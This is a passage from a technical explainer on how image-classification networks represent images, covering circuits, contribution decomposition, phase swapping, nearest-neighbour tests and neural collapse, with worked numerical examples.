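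The separation surprised the researchers because the network could have detected dogs by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. It is some evidence that InceptionV1 does not recognise dogs by fur texture alone. But a network can detect how the parts of a head are arranged and still give texture more weight when it classifies an image.

Editing the circuit shows more directly how it affects the label. In his slides, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that face right. Removing any useful animal detector might lower accuracy on animals, but one could predict which way the affected animals face only from the proposed circuit.

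### Measuring contributions to the label

Following weights by hand gets harder with every layer between a neuron and the label. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) automate part of the work in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They calculate how much each neuron contributes to the class score for a given image, then look for groups of neurons that contribute together.

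In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to a class's score is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of −3 contributes −6, and a higher activation would lower the score further.

Activations in earlier layers go through more rectification before they affect the score, so there is no single weight to multiply them by. One substitute is the slope, which is how fast the score changes with the activation. Multiplying the activation by the slope can give the wrong total. If the score is max(0, h − 1) and the activation h is 3, the slope is 1 and the product is 3, but the score is only 2. The Integrated Gradients method averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 gives the correct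 score of 2.

Melander and colleagues did this in ten steps for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, always using the score of the class the network ranked highest. They added up each channel's contributions over all positions. At every depth they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations, and they became more concentrated closer to the output. In early layers, channels that contributed strongly in favour of the class at some positions also tended to contribute strongly against it at others. Channels in later layers contributed more consistently in one direction.

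They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. Each of its features, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to support a label together. The modes matched ImageNet classes better than individual channels did, and better than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers.

Comparing contributions with activations isn't quite fair, because contributions are measured towards the winning class and so include information about that class, even though the autoencoder is given no labels. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 for both a panda and a teapot, but raises the panda score by 2 and lowers the teapot score by 1, its activation is the same for both pictures but its contributions are 2 and −1.

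The interventions avoid this problem because they measure changes in accuracy. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers found the mode that matched it best and removed the channels with the most weight in that mode. For black widow spiders, they used the best two modes and removed 2% of the channels. Accuracy fell greatly on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. Eliminating a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution rather than by activation. The effect became much more specific between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

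That jump is consistent with the transfer experiments, in which the earliest layers worked equally well for categories they weren't trained on. An edge detector helps the network recognize black widows and most other classes, so removing it can't affect black widows alone.

Melander and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the selected channels and removing the rest. The resulting networks could classify only the target class accurately. These accuracies alone don't show that the channels are sufficient to recognise a black widow, since a network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and 0% on everything else. Showing sufficiency requires counting how often the reduced network gives that label to other things.

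To see what the modes detect, the researchers traced contributions back through the selected channels to the pixels. Two modes in the seventh layer that matched "violin" picked out things like shiny wood and hands, and each picked out similar things in images of other classes. At this depth, the network seems to combine parts that several categories share. Hands often appear in photographs of violins but aren't part of the instrument, so a channel can contribute to the correct label by detecting what a person would call context.

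In ViT-B, a vision transformer, removing channels by contribution also worked better than removing them by activation, though less well than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of ViT-B, removing the channels most active for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself, which suggests that some of those channels counted against that class.

### Swapping phase between two images

Both the car recipe and the dog-head circuit depend on where parts are, and convert that arrangement into the activation of a later neuron. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) offers a way to check whether something similar happens throughout a network, by adapting a demonstration that Oppenheim and Lim published in 1981. A Fourier transform describes a photograph as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). When Oppenheim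 and Lim combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, people recognised the one that supplied the phases.

Yıldırım did this with the activations inside four networks. He took 2,488 pairs of images from different classes, combined the magnitudes from image A with the phases from image B at a chosen layer, and ran the rest of the network on the result. The phase of a real number is its sign, so if A has the values (2, −5, 1) and B has (−1, 3, 4), the hybrid is (−2, 5, 1).

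The networks chose among 100 classes, so guessing would match B's label 1% of the time. By the last block, the results were:

| Network | Normal accuracy | Label followed the phase or sign donor |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | about 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | about 93% | 88% |
| PRISM2D (uses complex numbers) | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet (filters waves instead of using attention) | about 78% | 75% |

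These are close to the highest rates possible, since the networks don't always label even an intact B correctly. The label began to follow the sign donor in the first block of the vision transformer, but only in the last few blocks of ResNet-50.

The ResNet result depends on where the signs are swapped. No activation is negative after rectification, so swapping signs there does nothing. Yıldırım therefore swapped them just before each block's final rectification. In the example above, rectification turns the hybrid into (0, 5, 1) and B into (0, 3, 4), so the same neurons are active in both. So in a ResNet, the swap transfers B's pattern of which neurons are active and where, but keeps the strengths from A. The 88% result shows that by the last block, this pattern largely determines the label.

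ResNet-50's early blocks do carry information about the class, but in a different form. When Yıldırım applied a Fourier transform across the grid of positions and swapped the phases between images, the predicted label matched that of the image that supplied the phases about 70% of the time near the second block. This effect faded in later blocks. Just before the final pooling, swapping only each channel's average over the image changed the label to the donor image's 93% of the time. That last result follows from the architecture, because pooling passes on only those averages. The change with depth is more informative, and suggests that ResNet-50 gradually converts the arrangement of features into a list of which channels are active, a conversion the invented car detector makes in a single step.

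Some of the agreement with the sign donor comes from arithmetic, though. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If two long lists contain independent random numbers centred on zero, a hybrid with the magnitudes of the first and the signs of the second has a cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the second and about 0 with the first. Class scores depend heavily on direction, so a hybrid would tend to get the sign donor's label even if the network had no special code based on signs.

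Yıldırım measured similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 between hybrids and their phase donors, but argues that such values are inflated and that the predicted label is better evidence. When he replaced B with a third image, C, the label switched to C, though the arithmetic predicts that too. The arithmetic doesn't predict the difference between layers, because the same calculation applies in ResNet-50's early blocks, where the label rarely followed the sign donor.

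Replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch of images gives better evidence that exact strengths matter little. The vision transformer stayed above 90% accuracy. ResNet-50 fell almost to chance when the replacement was made after rectification, but averaging at that point also activates neurons that should be silent, so it destroys the pattern of which neurons are active as well as their strengths.

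### How much the recipes leave out

Researchers have read only a small part of any network in this way. According to Olah's slides, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and his group understood about 3,000 of them quite well. In the early layers, they understood about 80%. Understanding a neuron is only preparation for understanding its connections, and even that can be slow. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months.

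The researchers also chose which circuits to present. Curves, cars and dog heads have parts with obvious names and positions, which makes their weights easier to interpret than those of a neuron that responds to some animal body parts and many other things. The published circuits show that some neurons combine earlier features in ways people can understand from the weights, but estimating how common such neurons are would require a random sample. That sample would not show whether the same circuits recur in other networks.

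Even a readable circuit usually omits many small weights. Ten large inputs that contribute 1 each can be outweighed by 2,000 inputs that contribute −0.01 each, and looking at only the ten largest weights wouldn't reveal this. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges uncertainty about how much the small weights matter. Neurons with several meanings make the problem worse. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

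When tracing influence across several layers, researchers often multiply successive weights together and ignore the rectification in between, which can hide a real influence. InceptionV1's boundary detectors take input from high-low frequency detectors facing opposite ways. Suppose fine texture on the left has a weight of 1 to one of these detectors and −1 to the other, and the boundary detector adds their outputs. Multiplying the weights gives 1 and −1, which sum to 0. With rectification, an input of 1 makes the first detector output 1 and the second output 0, so the boundary detector receives 1.

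A network's behaviour also depends on operations that are not visible in its weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a widely used copy of the network differed slightly from the original in a normalisation step, which changed its behaviour significantly.

Pruning can extract circuits without anyone choosing them by eye. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removes connections and scores how well the remaining circuit reproduces the function of a category's output neuron. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% of the connections, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's.

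A circuit that scores higher than the full network cannot be an accurate smaller copy of it. The study suggests that the full network uses inhibition to resolve competition between categories, and that pruning removes much of this interference. A circuit for one category could therefore show which features support that category but omit the connections that lead the network to choose a different label. Circuits for different categories shared from under 1% to over 99% of their connections.

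## Measuring whether related images produce similar activations

A circuit explains how one neuron gets its activation. The second observation from 2012, that similar-looking images produce similar activations in layers near the output, is about all the neurons in a layer. To test it, researchers have to measure the distance between the activations that two photographs produce. The usual procedure has six steps.

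1. Choose a layer.
2. Run the network on a collection of photographs and record the layer's activations for each one.
3. Decide what to do about positions. Each neuron in a convolutional layer has a grid of activations, and the vector can include either the whole grid or just its average.
4. Choose a measure of distance between vectors.
5. Pick one photograph as the query and rank the others by distance. The closest few are its nearest neighbours.
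6. Compare the result with chance. Every query has nearest neighbours, even in a network that has learned nothing.

The third step can change which images count as similar. Suppose an edge detector covers four positions. A picture with an edge on the far left gives (3, 0, 0, 0), one with the same edge on the far right gives (0, 0, 0, 3), and a blank wall gives (0, 0, 0, 0). If we keep the whole grid, the first picture is 4.24 away from the second but only 3 away from the wall. If we average, both edge pictures become 0.75 and the wall stays at 0. But averaging also discards where features appear, so a car and an upside-down car could end up with the same vector.

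Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared the two options in a language model. A sentence's activations predicted those of its translation better when averaged over the pieces of the sentence than when every piece was kept in order. They think this is because averaging removes irrelevant information about position. Averaging may also help with photographs of the same object in different places, though the comparison used only text.

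Position matters most in early layers. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rotated and enlarged five photographs and measured how far each image's activation vector moved from the original. Small changes had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7. We can't compare the raw distances between the two layers, because the layers have different numbers of neurons and different typical activations. Comparing nearest neighbours avoids this problem, because they depend only on the order of distances within a layer.

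### Distance and angle

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Cosine similarity measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Distance and cosine similarity can rank images differently. Suppose a layer has one neuron for fur and one for ears, and the query's vector is (1, 1). The vector (1, 0) is nearer by distance, at 1 away compared with 4.24 for (4, 4). But (4, 4) is nearer by angle, because it points in the same direction as the query and has a cosine of 1, compared with 0.71 for (1, 0). Cosine gives the more sensible answer if (4, 4) comes from the same dog photographed with more contrast, but it discards useful information if larger activations mean that there is more fur in the picture.

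The disagreement disappears if we first scale every vector to length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that the squared distance then equals 2(1 − cosine), so both measures give the same neighbours. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and its squared distance from (1, 0) is 2 × (1 − 0.707), or 0.59.

A harder problem is that a neuron's scale can be arbitrary. With the query at (1, 1) again, image A at (2, 1) is 1 away and image B at (1, 3) is 2 away. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by four and dividing its class weights by four leaves every class score unchanged, so the network labels every image as before, but A is now 4 away and B is still 2 away. Rescaling the second neuron this way instead reverses the images' order by cosine similarity.

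Bouhsine was replying to Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, who pointed out this problem in 2024 for models used in recommendation systems. He argues that cosine similarity is reliable if the vectors are kept at length 1 during training, but that rescaling them to length 1 afterwards doesn't fix the problem. The standard ImageNet classifiers are trained without this constraint. Training doesn't set their neurons' scales at random, so this isn't a reason to dismiss their neighbours, but it would be worth rescaling the neurons to equal variance and checking whether the neighbours change.

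### AlexNet's neighbours

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* represents each image as a vector of the 4,096 activations in the network's last hidden layer. For each of five test images, the researchers displayed the six training images whose vectors were closest to its own by Euclidean distance.

The retrieved dogs and elephants had varied poses, and their pixels were generally not close to the query's, so the network was not merely passing on a resemblance already present in the pixel values. The researchers contrasted this result with autoencoders trained on raw pixels, which tend to retrieve images with similar patterns of edges, whatever the images show.

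Chance isn't a plausible explanation either, because a randomly chosen image has the right label about once in a thousand tries. But the figure shows only five queries and gives no score, so a reader can't judge from it how often the neighbours are wrong. The supplementary material has many more examples. AlexNet gave the wrong label to 37.5% of the images in this test set, so presumably many queries have less convincing neighbours.

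The test also reveals little about typical pairs of images, because it uses only the six nearest images out of 1.2 million, the closest 0.0005%. A network could put elephants seen from the side in one region and elephants seen from the front in a distant one, and each elephant's six nearest neighbours would still be elephants. The variety of poses in the figure is some evidence against that split. To find out whether elephants in general have similar activations, we would also need the distances between randomly chosen elephants.

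### Masking the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether hiding the same part of the face changes the activations in the same way for different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part, such as the left eye, in each one. Then they subtracted the masked image's activation vector from the original's and kept only the sign of each difference.

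Suppose masking one dog's eye changes four activations in the directions (+, −, 0, +) and masking another's changes them in the directions (+, −, 0, −). The signs differ in one place out of four, which gives a score of 0.25. A lower score means a more consistent effect. These were the average scores:

| | Random parts | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
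| Layer 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than masking random parts. The evidence for noses is weaker because the margins of error overlap. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes some correspondence between the parts of different dogs, even though it has no built-in mechanism for matching them.

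This control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Layer 5 still has a grid of positions, and dogs facing the camera have their eyes in roughly the same place. Masking that place in every picture would tend to change the same entries in the vector, whatever was there, while random masks would change different entries because they fall in different places. A better control would mask one fixed position that contains no matching part, or use dogs whose eyes are in different places.

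The difference nearly vanished in layer 7, and was much smaller than the margins of error. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that this may be because the upper layers distinguish breeds. This could be right, but layer 7 also has no grid of positions, so the simpler explanation predicts the same result. The test appeared in their 2013 preprint but not in the version published in 2014.

### Scoring thousands of neighbour lists

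We can score a neighbour test by counting how many neighbours share the query's label. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), using 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. They found the 30 nearest neighbours of each photograph by Euclidean distance. About 0.3% of neighbours would match by chance.

In a 152-layer ResNet, the share was still only 10% at layer 142, then rose to 72% by the end of the network. In smaller ResNets and VGG networks, the share also stayed flat for many layers before rising sharply. The photographs came from the training set, so the network had already learned to label them, and new photographs would probably score lower.

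The network does regroup images in the first 142 layers, despite the flat stretch. Comparing neighbours by class label misses this because an Eskimo dog counts as a wrong neighbour for a husky, just as a teapot does. Doimo and colleagues therefore looked for dense clusters of images without using the labels. The raw pixels formed two clusters, roughly of light and dark images, which disappeared by layer 34. Two new clusters had formed by layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of man-made things. By layer 148 there were separate clusters for groups such as insects, birds and ships, and single classes separated last.

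In the middle layers, a few images, called hubs, were neighbours of most other images. Each query has 30 neighbours, so an image appears in 30 lists on average, but at layer 34 one image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 lists. The hubs were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a plain background.

Hubs arise easily when vectors have many dimensions. For example, three images might have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while a faint, plain image has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first three are 1.41 from one another but only 0.91 from the plain image, so the plain image is the nearest neighbour of all three. Cosine similarity gives the same result, because the three have a cosine of 0 with one another and 0.58 with the plain image.

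Newer networks have hubs too. Of the image networks that *GICDM* (2026) examined, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, was the least affected. Even so, the top 1% of ImageNet images appeared in its lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared. Anyone interpreting a retrieved image should first check how many other queries also retrieve it.

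### The same test on four newer networks

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, repeated the neighbour test on networks with different architectures and training:

| Network | Architecture | Training task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | Transformer | Predict the next pixel | 1,362 million |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Match a second network's output for altered versions of the same image | 1,136 million |
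| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Label ImageNet photographs | 350 million |
| ViT | Transformer | Label ImageNet photographs | 304 million |

They used cosine similarity to find neighbours among 100,000 images from a larger version of ImageNet. For each network, they compared the second layer, a middle layer and the second-to-last layer.

One query was a sporting dog on grass. In the early layers, all the neighbours had green natural backgrounds, often lawns, but few had much else in common with the query. In the middle layers, many were four-legged mammals, often in the same position in the frame as the dog. In the late layers of every network except iGPT, all the neighbours were dogs, often of the same breed, but not always in the same position. Some of ConvNeXt's late-layer neighbours were on logs or wooden floors.

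An image of a flower showed a similar pattern. Its neighbours in early layers included fruit, butterflies and mushrooms of similar colour and shape, while those in late layers were flowers of the same species, again except in iGPT. Some neighbours were duplicate images in ImageNet. A duplicate will be close to its copy in any layer of any network, so researchers should remove duplicates before counting matches.

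### Colour, edges and texture

Mahaut and Baroni also scored the neighbours, which the AlexNet paper didn't do. They measured three simple properties in 2,000 images: the proportion of pixels on edges, the balance of red against blue, and texture, measured by how much brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. For each property, they grouped the 100 images with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest, making nine groups in total. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it.

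If the images were scattered at random, 15.2% of neighbours would share a group. This is higher than one in nine (11.1%) because some images belong to more than one group. In the early layers of all four networks, over 48% of neighbours shared a group. The share fell considerably in the later layers of the two classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt. It stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT, and in iGPT it peaked at 51% in the middle layer. Colour mattered a lot in every network, and most of all in iGPT.

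The early layers group images by simple properties, but some of this grouping may come straight from the pixels. Doimo and colleagues found that pixel vectors already separate light images from dark ones. Pixel vectors would probably separate reddish images from bluish ones too. Running the same count on raw pixels would show how much the early layers add.

The results for late layers need a different baseline. Photographs in the same category often share colours and textures. For example, geese are often photographed on grass and ships on water, so even a network that grouped images purely by category would score above 15.2%. We could estimate that network's score by choosing neighbours at random from the query's own category.

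The neighbour test cannot establish Mahaut and Baroni's conclusion that classifiers discard information about simple properties in their final layers. It seems safer to say that these properties have less influence on distance there. Suppose a change of colour alters one activation by 1, while a change of category alters fifty activations by 1 each. The colour change adds 1 to the squared distance and the category change adds 50, so colour will hardly affect which images are neighbours, but a linear probe could still read it perfectly from that one neuron. Fel and colleagues did find colours such as those of grass and sky among the features in ResNet-50's last hidden layer.

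### Neighbours that share a camera

People choose which properties to count, and they may overlook ones they can't see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks for traces of how a photograph was taken and stored. Using photographs from Flickr, the researchers measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). The share was 70.0% in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, 57.1% in a ConvNeXt, 54.1% in DINOv2 and 53.1% in a ViT trained on labels. If the two types of camera were equally common, chance would give 50%.

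People may photograph different things with their phones, which could explain some of this. To rule it out, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both types of camera and tested whether a network could find the matching picture. Networks did worse when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. In some cases, accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

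They also changed how strongly ImageNet photographs were compressed, often too subtly for people to notice. In the sensitive networks, labelling by nearest neighbours became more accurate when images in the query's class had the same compression as the query and all other images had a different compression. Reversing this made it less accurate. Only the compression changed, so this is good evidence that compression affects the distances. The effect was largest in networks trained with captions and smallest in those trained without labels or captions. DINOv2 was trained without either, so its neighbours can depend heavily on colour and texture without depending much on compression.

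### Whether neighbours get the same names

To measure whether neighbours show the same kind of thing, Mahaut and Baroni used ManyNames, a dataset in which several people have named the object in each picture. They compared the names for two images with the Jaccard index:

J = number of shared names / number of different names in total

If people call one image "dog", "puppy" and "animal" and another "dog", "pet" and "animal", the images share two of the four different names, so the index is 0.5. The researchers calculated this index for 50 randomly chosen images and their ten nearest neighbours in each layer.

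The index rose from early to late layers in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. It depends partly on vocabulary, since two pictures of the same dog can score below 1 if people use different words for them, so it is more useful for comparing layers than for judging a single layer. The sample of 50 queries is also fairly small. Still, the index is better evidence than a reader's impression of a figure, because the people who named the pictures didn't know which ones a network would group together.

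DINOv2 grouped images by category even though its training used no category labels, so labels evidently aren't the only thing that can make images of the same class produce similar activations. Its late neighbours also shared simple properties, which means a network can group images by category and still group them by colour or texture. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that DINOv2's training rewards keeping details that distinguish individual images. They also note that it has the widest layers of the four networks, which would leave more room for such details.

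iGPT is the exception. Its neighbours had few names in common at any depth, with a slight peak in the middle layers. Linear probes on three other sets of photographs gave a similar result, with accuracy declining after about halfway through the network. Acevedo and colleagues also found, using pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class, that information about the class was concentrated in the middle of a version of iGPT but in the final layers of DINOv2. Predicting the next pixel depends more on nearby pixels than on what the whole picture shows, so iGPT's last layers have little reason to group images by category. Depth alone, then, doesn't make a network's last layers group images this way.

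### Comparing neighbours between networks

Mahaut and Baroni also tested whether the neighbours in one layer predict those in another, in the same network or a different one. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in layer A and finds its rank among the image's neighbours in layer B:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2 / N) × average rank in B

With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A. For example, if A represents shape and colour but B represents only shape, an image's nearest neighbour in A will also be close in B, but its nearest neighbour in B may have a different colour and be far away in A.

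Early layers generally predicted other networks' early layers best, and the same was true of middle and late layers. iGPT was an exception because its own layers were so alike, with an imbalance of at most 0.15, that a layer of another network predicted all of them about equally well. They most resembled the early layers of the other networks. In the dog example, the late layers of the other three networks shared two of their top three neighbours. This overlap is striking among 100,000 images, but one query can't establish how common it is.

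DINOv2's last layers were the hardest to predict. The imbalance towards them was always above 0.4 and reached 0.92 from an early layer of iGPT. In the other direction, a late layer of DINOv2 predicted ViT's layers with an imbalance of 0.4 or less and iGPT's with 0.6 or less. Between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, the imbalance was about 0.5 in both directions. Mahaut and Baroni infer that DINOv2 holds information the other networks lack, perhaps including colour and edges. That fits their count of simple properties, but the imbalance doesn't show what the extra information is, and something irrelevant to the picture's content could produce the same asymmetry.

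In the transformers, neighbours changed gradually from layer to layer, but in ConvNeXt the imbalance with the middle layer jumped up and down between adjacent layers. Probes for single classes also fluctuated. For example, a probe for pizza reached 100% accuracy in an early layer, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then spiked again several times.

The probe results are less dramatic than they look, because the researchers tested each probe on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. The full set has only 50 photographs per class, so the test included about five of pizza. But the other networks had smoother curves with equally small tests, so noise can't easily explain the whole difference. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the cause may be convolution, which combines only nearby activations. But a ConvNeXt trained by the method used for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, changed much more smoothly,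 so convolution can't be the only cause.

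## Ruling out simpler explanations of similar activations

If a husky photograph's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer are mostly huskies, the network may have learned something interesting about huskies, but there are simpler explanations, and each needs its own control. Training may force photographs with the same label together, or the architecture may group them even with random weights. The photographs may share a snowy background, or the distances may depend mostly on something like contrast.

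### What the labels force

The network labels a photograph "husky" only if the husky score is higher than the score of every other class *k*. Using the class-score formula, that means

(w_husky − wₖ) · h + (b_husky − bₖ) > 0

For each *k*, this inequality divides the activation space in two along a flat boundary. With 1,000 classes, the activations for every photograph the network labels "husky" lie on the same side of all 999 boundaries between husky and another class. Accurate labelling therefore guarantees that the activations for husky photographs share a region, whatever the network has learned about dogs.

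Activations in the region where a network gives the same label aren't necessarily close together. Suppose a network chooses between two labels using two neurons, with weights (1, 0) for husky, (0, 1) for teapot, and no biases. It labels an image "husky" whenever the first activation is larger than the second. It correctly labels huskies at (1, 0) and (10, 9) even though they are 12.7 apart, while a teapot at (0, 1) is only 1.4 from the first husky.

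Long training does bring them close together, because the loss keeps falling after the network gets every training label right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, well past that point. They found four changes in the last hidden layer, which they call neural collapse:

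- The vectors for each class shrink towards their average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all the images, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- Each class's list of weights comes to point in the same direction as its average.
- The network's label comes to match the class with the nearest average.

If we scale the averages of C classes to length 1 and call the cosine between any two of them *c*, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. The sum is zero because we measured the averages from their common centre, so c = −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the averages would be 120° apart, and with 1,000 the cosine would be about −0.001, so they would be almost at right angles.

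After complete collapse, every training husky would have only huskies as its nearest neighbours, so a neighbour test on training photographs would add no information beyond the training accuracy. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite an experiment with random labels to support the idea that collapse can happen regardless of what the images show. A network that memorised random labels could give a husky, a teapot and a bridge nearly identical vectors if they shared a label. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used a network trained on randomly labelled ImageNet photographs as a control in a comparison with the human brain, and such a network would also be a good control for neighbour tests.

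*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a small ResNet's collapse on its training images didn't carry over to test images, although Yang and colleagues also cite a 2021 study that found collapse on new images and even new classes. The gap between training and test results can be large. Papyan and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet, for example, labelled at least 99.6% of its training photographs correctly but only 64.5% of the test photographs. Doimo and colleagues measured their 72% of matching neighbours on training photographs, so collapse on those photographs may account for much of that figure.

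### Similarity across labels

Complete collapse would also put every pair of classes equally far apart, so a husky would be no closer to an Eskimo dog than to a teapot. Papyan and colleagues point out that every pair would then be equally easy to confuse. So if related classes have similar activations, training on the labels can't be the reason, since it pushes all classes apart equally. Similarity between classes is therefore much better evidence than similarity within one.

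In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) describe a leopard photograph that scores much higher for "jaguar" than for "bookcase". They argue that the similarity between leopards and jaguars comes from the pictures, not the labels. They also note that ImageNet networks have a much lower top-5 error than top-1 error. If the ranking below first place were arbitrary, a correct label that missed first place would rank second to fifth only 4 times in 999.

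Yang and colleagues tested how the pictures themselves influence activations by changing the labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unlikely pairs, such as deer with truck and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its activations collapsed into five clusters. Within each cluster, the two original classes still formed separate groups. They split each cluster in two automatically, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier sorted new photographs into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

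The training labels didn't require the network to separate deer from trucks, so the separation must come from the pictures. But deer and trucks look very different, and the researchers knew to look for two groups in each cluster. Separating huskies from Eskimo dogs this way would be far more impressive, because the two breeds look alike.

They also did the reverse, splitting each class at random into two labels. Partway through training, the activations formed ten clusters that matched the real classes, and these split into twenty only later, to fit the arbitrary labels. So the structure of the pictures seems to affect the activations first, and the labels reshape them afterwards.

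### How similarity between classes develops

Filus and Żarski (2026) found a similar order of events in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*. They trained six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on Mini-ImageNet. After each pass through the data, they calculated the cosine similarity between the weight vectors of every pair of classes.

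The class weights changed in three phases during training. First, each class's weights quickly became more similar to those of its closest classes, and this similarity peaked after about 15 passes through the training data in the convolutional networks and 40 in the transformers. The weights of the closest classes then became less similar again, and in the third phase the similarities stabilized. A ResNet-18 formed two large groups of classes, animals and man-made things, within five passes.

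The researchers also compared these similarities with distances between the class names in WordNet. Most of the increase in agreement came in the first 25 passes, while accuracy kept improving substantially for 50 to 100 passes. Agreement then fell slightly and levelled off. Early on, the networks often confused unrelated classes, but their later mistakes were mostly between related ones.

Similarity across labels rises early, while accuracy is still low, which is good evidence that it isn't just a by-product of high accuracy. We would expect the later separation if training on the labels gradually pushes classes apart, although the distances between classes remain far from equal.

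These similarities are between weights, however, while the neighbour tests compare activations. If two classes had identical weights for fur but no photograph of either activated the fur neuron, their weights would look similar even though the neuron contributed nothing to the similarity of their images. Neural collapse makes the two measures agree, because each class's weights then point towards its average activations, but this isn't guaranteed early in training. Repeating the measurement with average activations on new photographs would compare the activations directly.

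Whether similar activations are surprising also depends on the labels used in training. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on ImageNet with as few as two classes. One version used eight classes, based on whether something was natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Huskies and Eskimo dogs have the same label in that version, so similar activations for them would be much less informative than in a network trained to tell them apart.

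### Training without category labels

We can remove the category labels entirely. Wu and colleagues did this with instance discrimination, which treats every training photograph as its own class, so that ImageNet has about 1.28 million classes with one picture in each. The network turns each photograph into a vector **v** of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the program stores a vector **v**ᵢ for every photograph. The probability that the network is looking at photograph *i* is

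P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ · v / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · v / τ)

The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If **v** has a cosine of 0.9 with its own stored vector and 0.5 with another photograph's, its own photograph gets about 300 times the probability of the other. Summing over all the photographs at every step would be too slow, so the researchers estimated the sum from a sample of 4,096.

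Training rewards the network for telling every photograph apart from every other, including two photographs of the same whippet. If photographs of whippets still end up close together, it is despite the training objective. To test this, the researchers predicted the label of each new photograph by a vote among the 200 nearest training photographs, with closer ones counting for more. The prediction was correct for 31.3% of images with an AlexNet and 46.5% with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

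The result also depended on the number of training photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on 0.1% of ImageNet scored 3.9%, compared with 41.0% for one trained on all of it. Wu and colleagues found that the ten nearest photographs still looked similar to the query even when none of them had the right label.

Photographs of the same kind of thing can have similar activations even in a network trained without category labels, which agrees with what Mahaut and Baroni found for DINOv2. Labels do seem to help, since a ResNet-50 trained with them classifies about 77% of images correctly. Even without labels, people influenced the data, because they chose the photographs as examples of 1,000 things.

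### Untrained networks and raw pixels

Some of the similarity exists before training. Wu and colleagues ran their neighbour vote on a network with random weights and got 3.5%, which is 35 times chance. They also trained linear classifiers on each convolutional layer of AlexNet:

| AlexNet layer | Random weights | Trained by instance discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 26.5% |
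| 3 | 16.9% | 31.8% |
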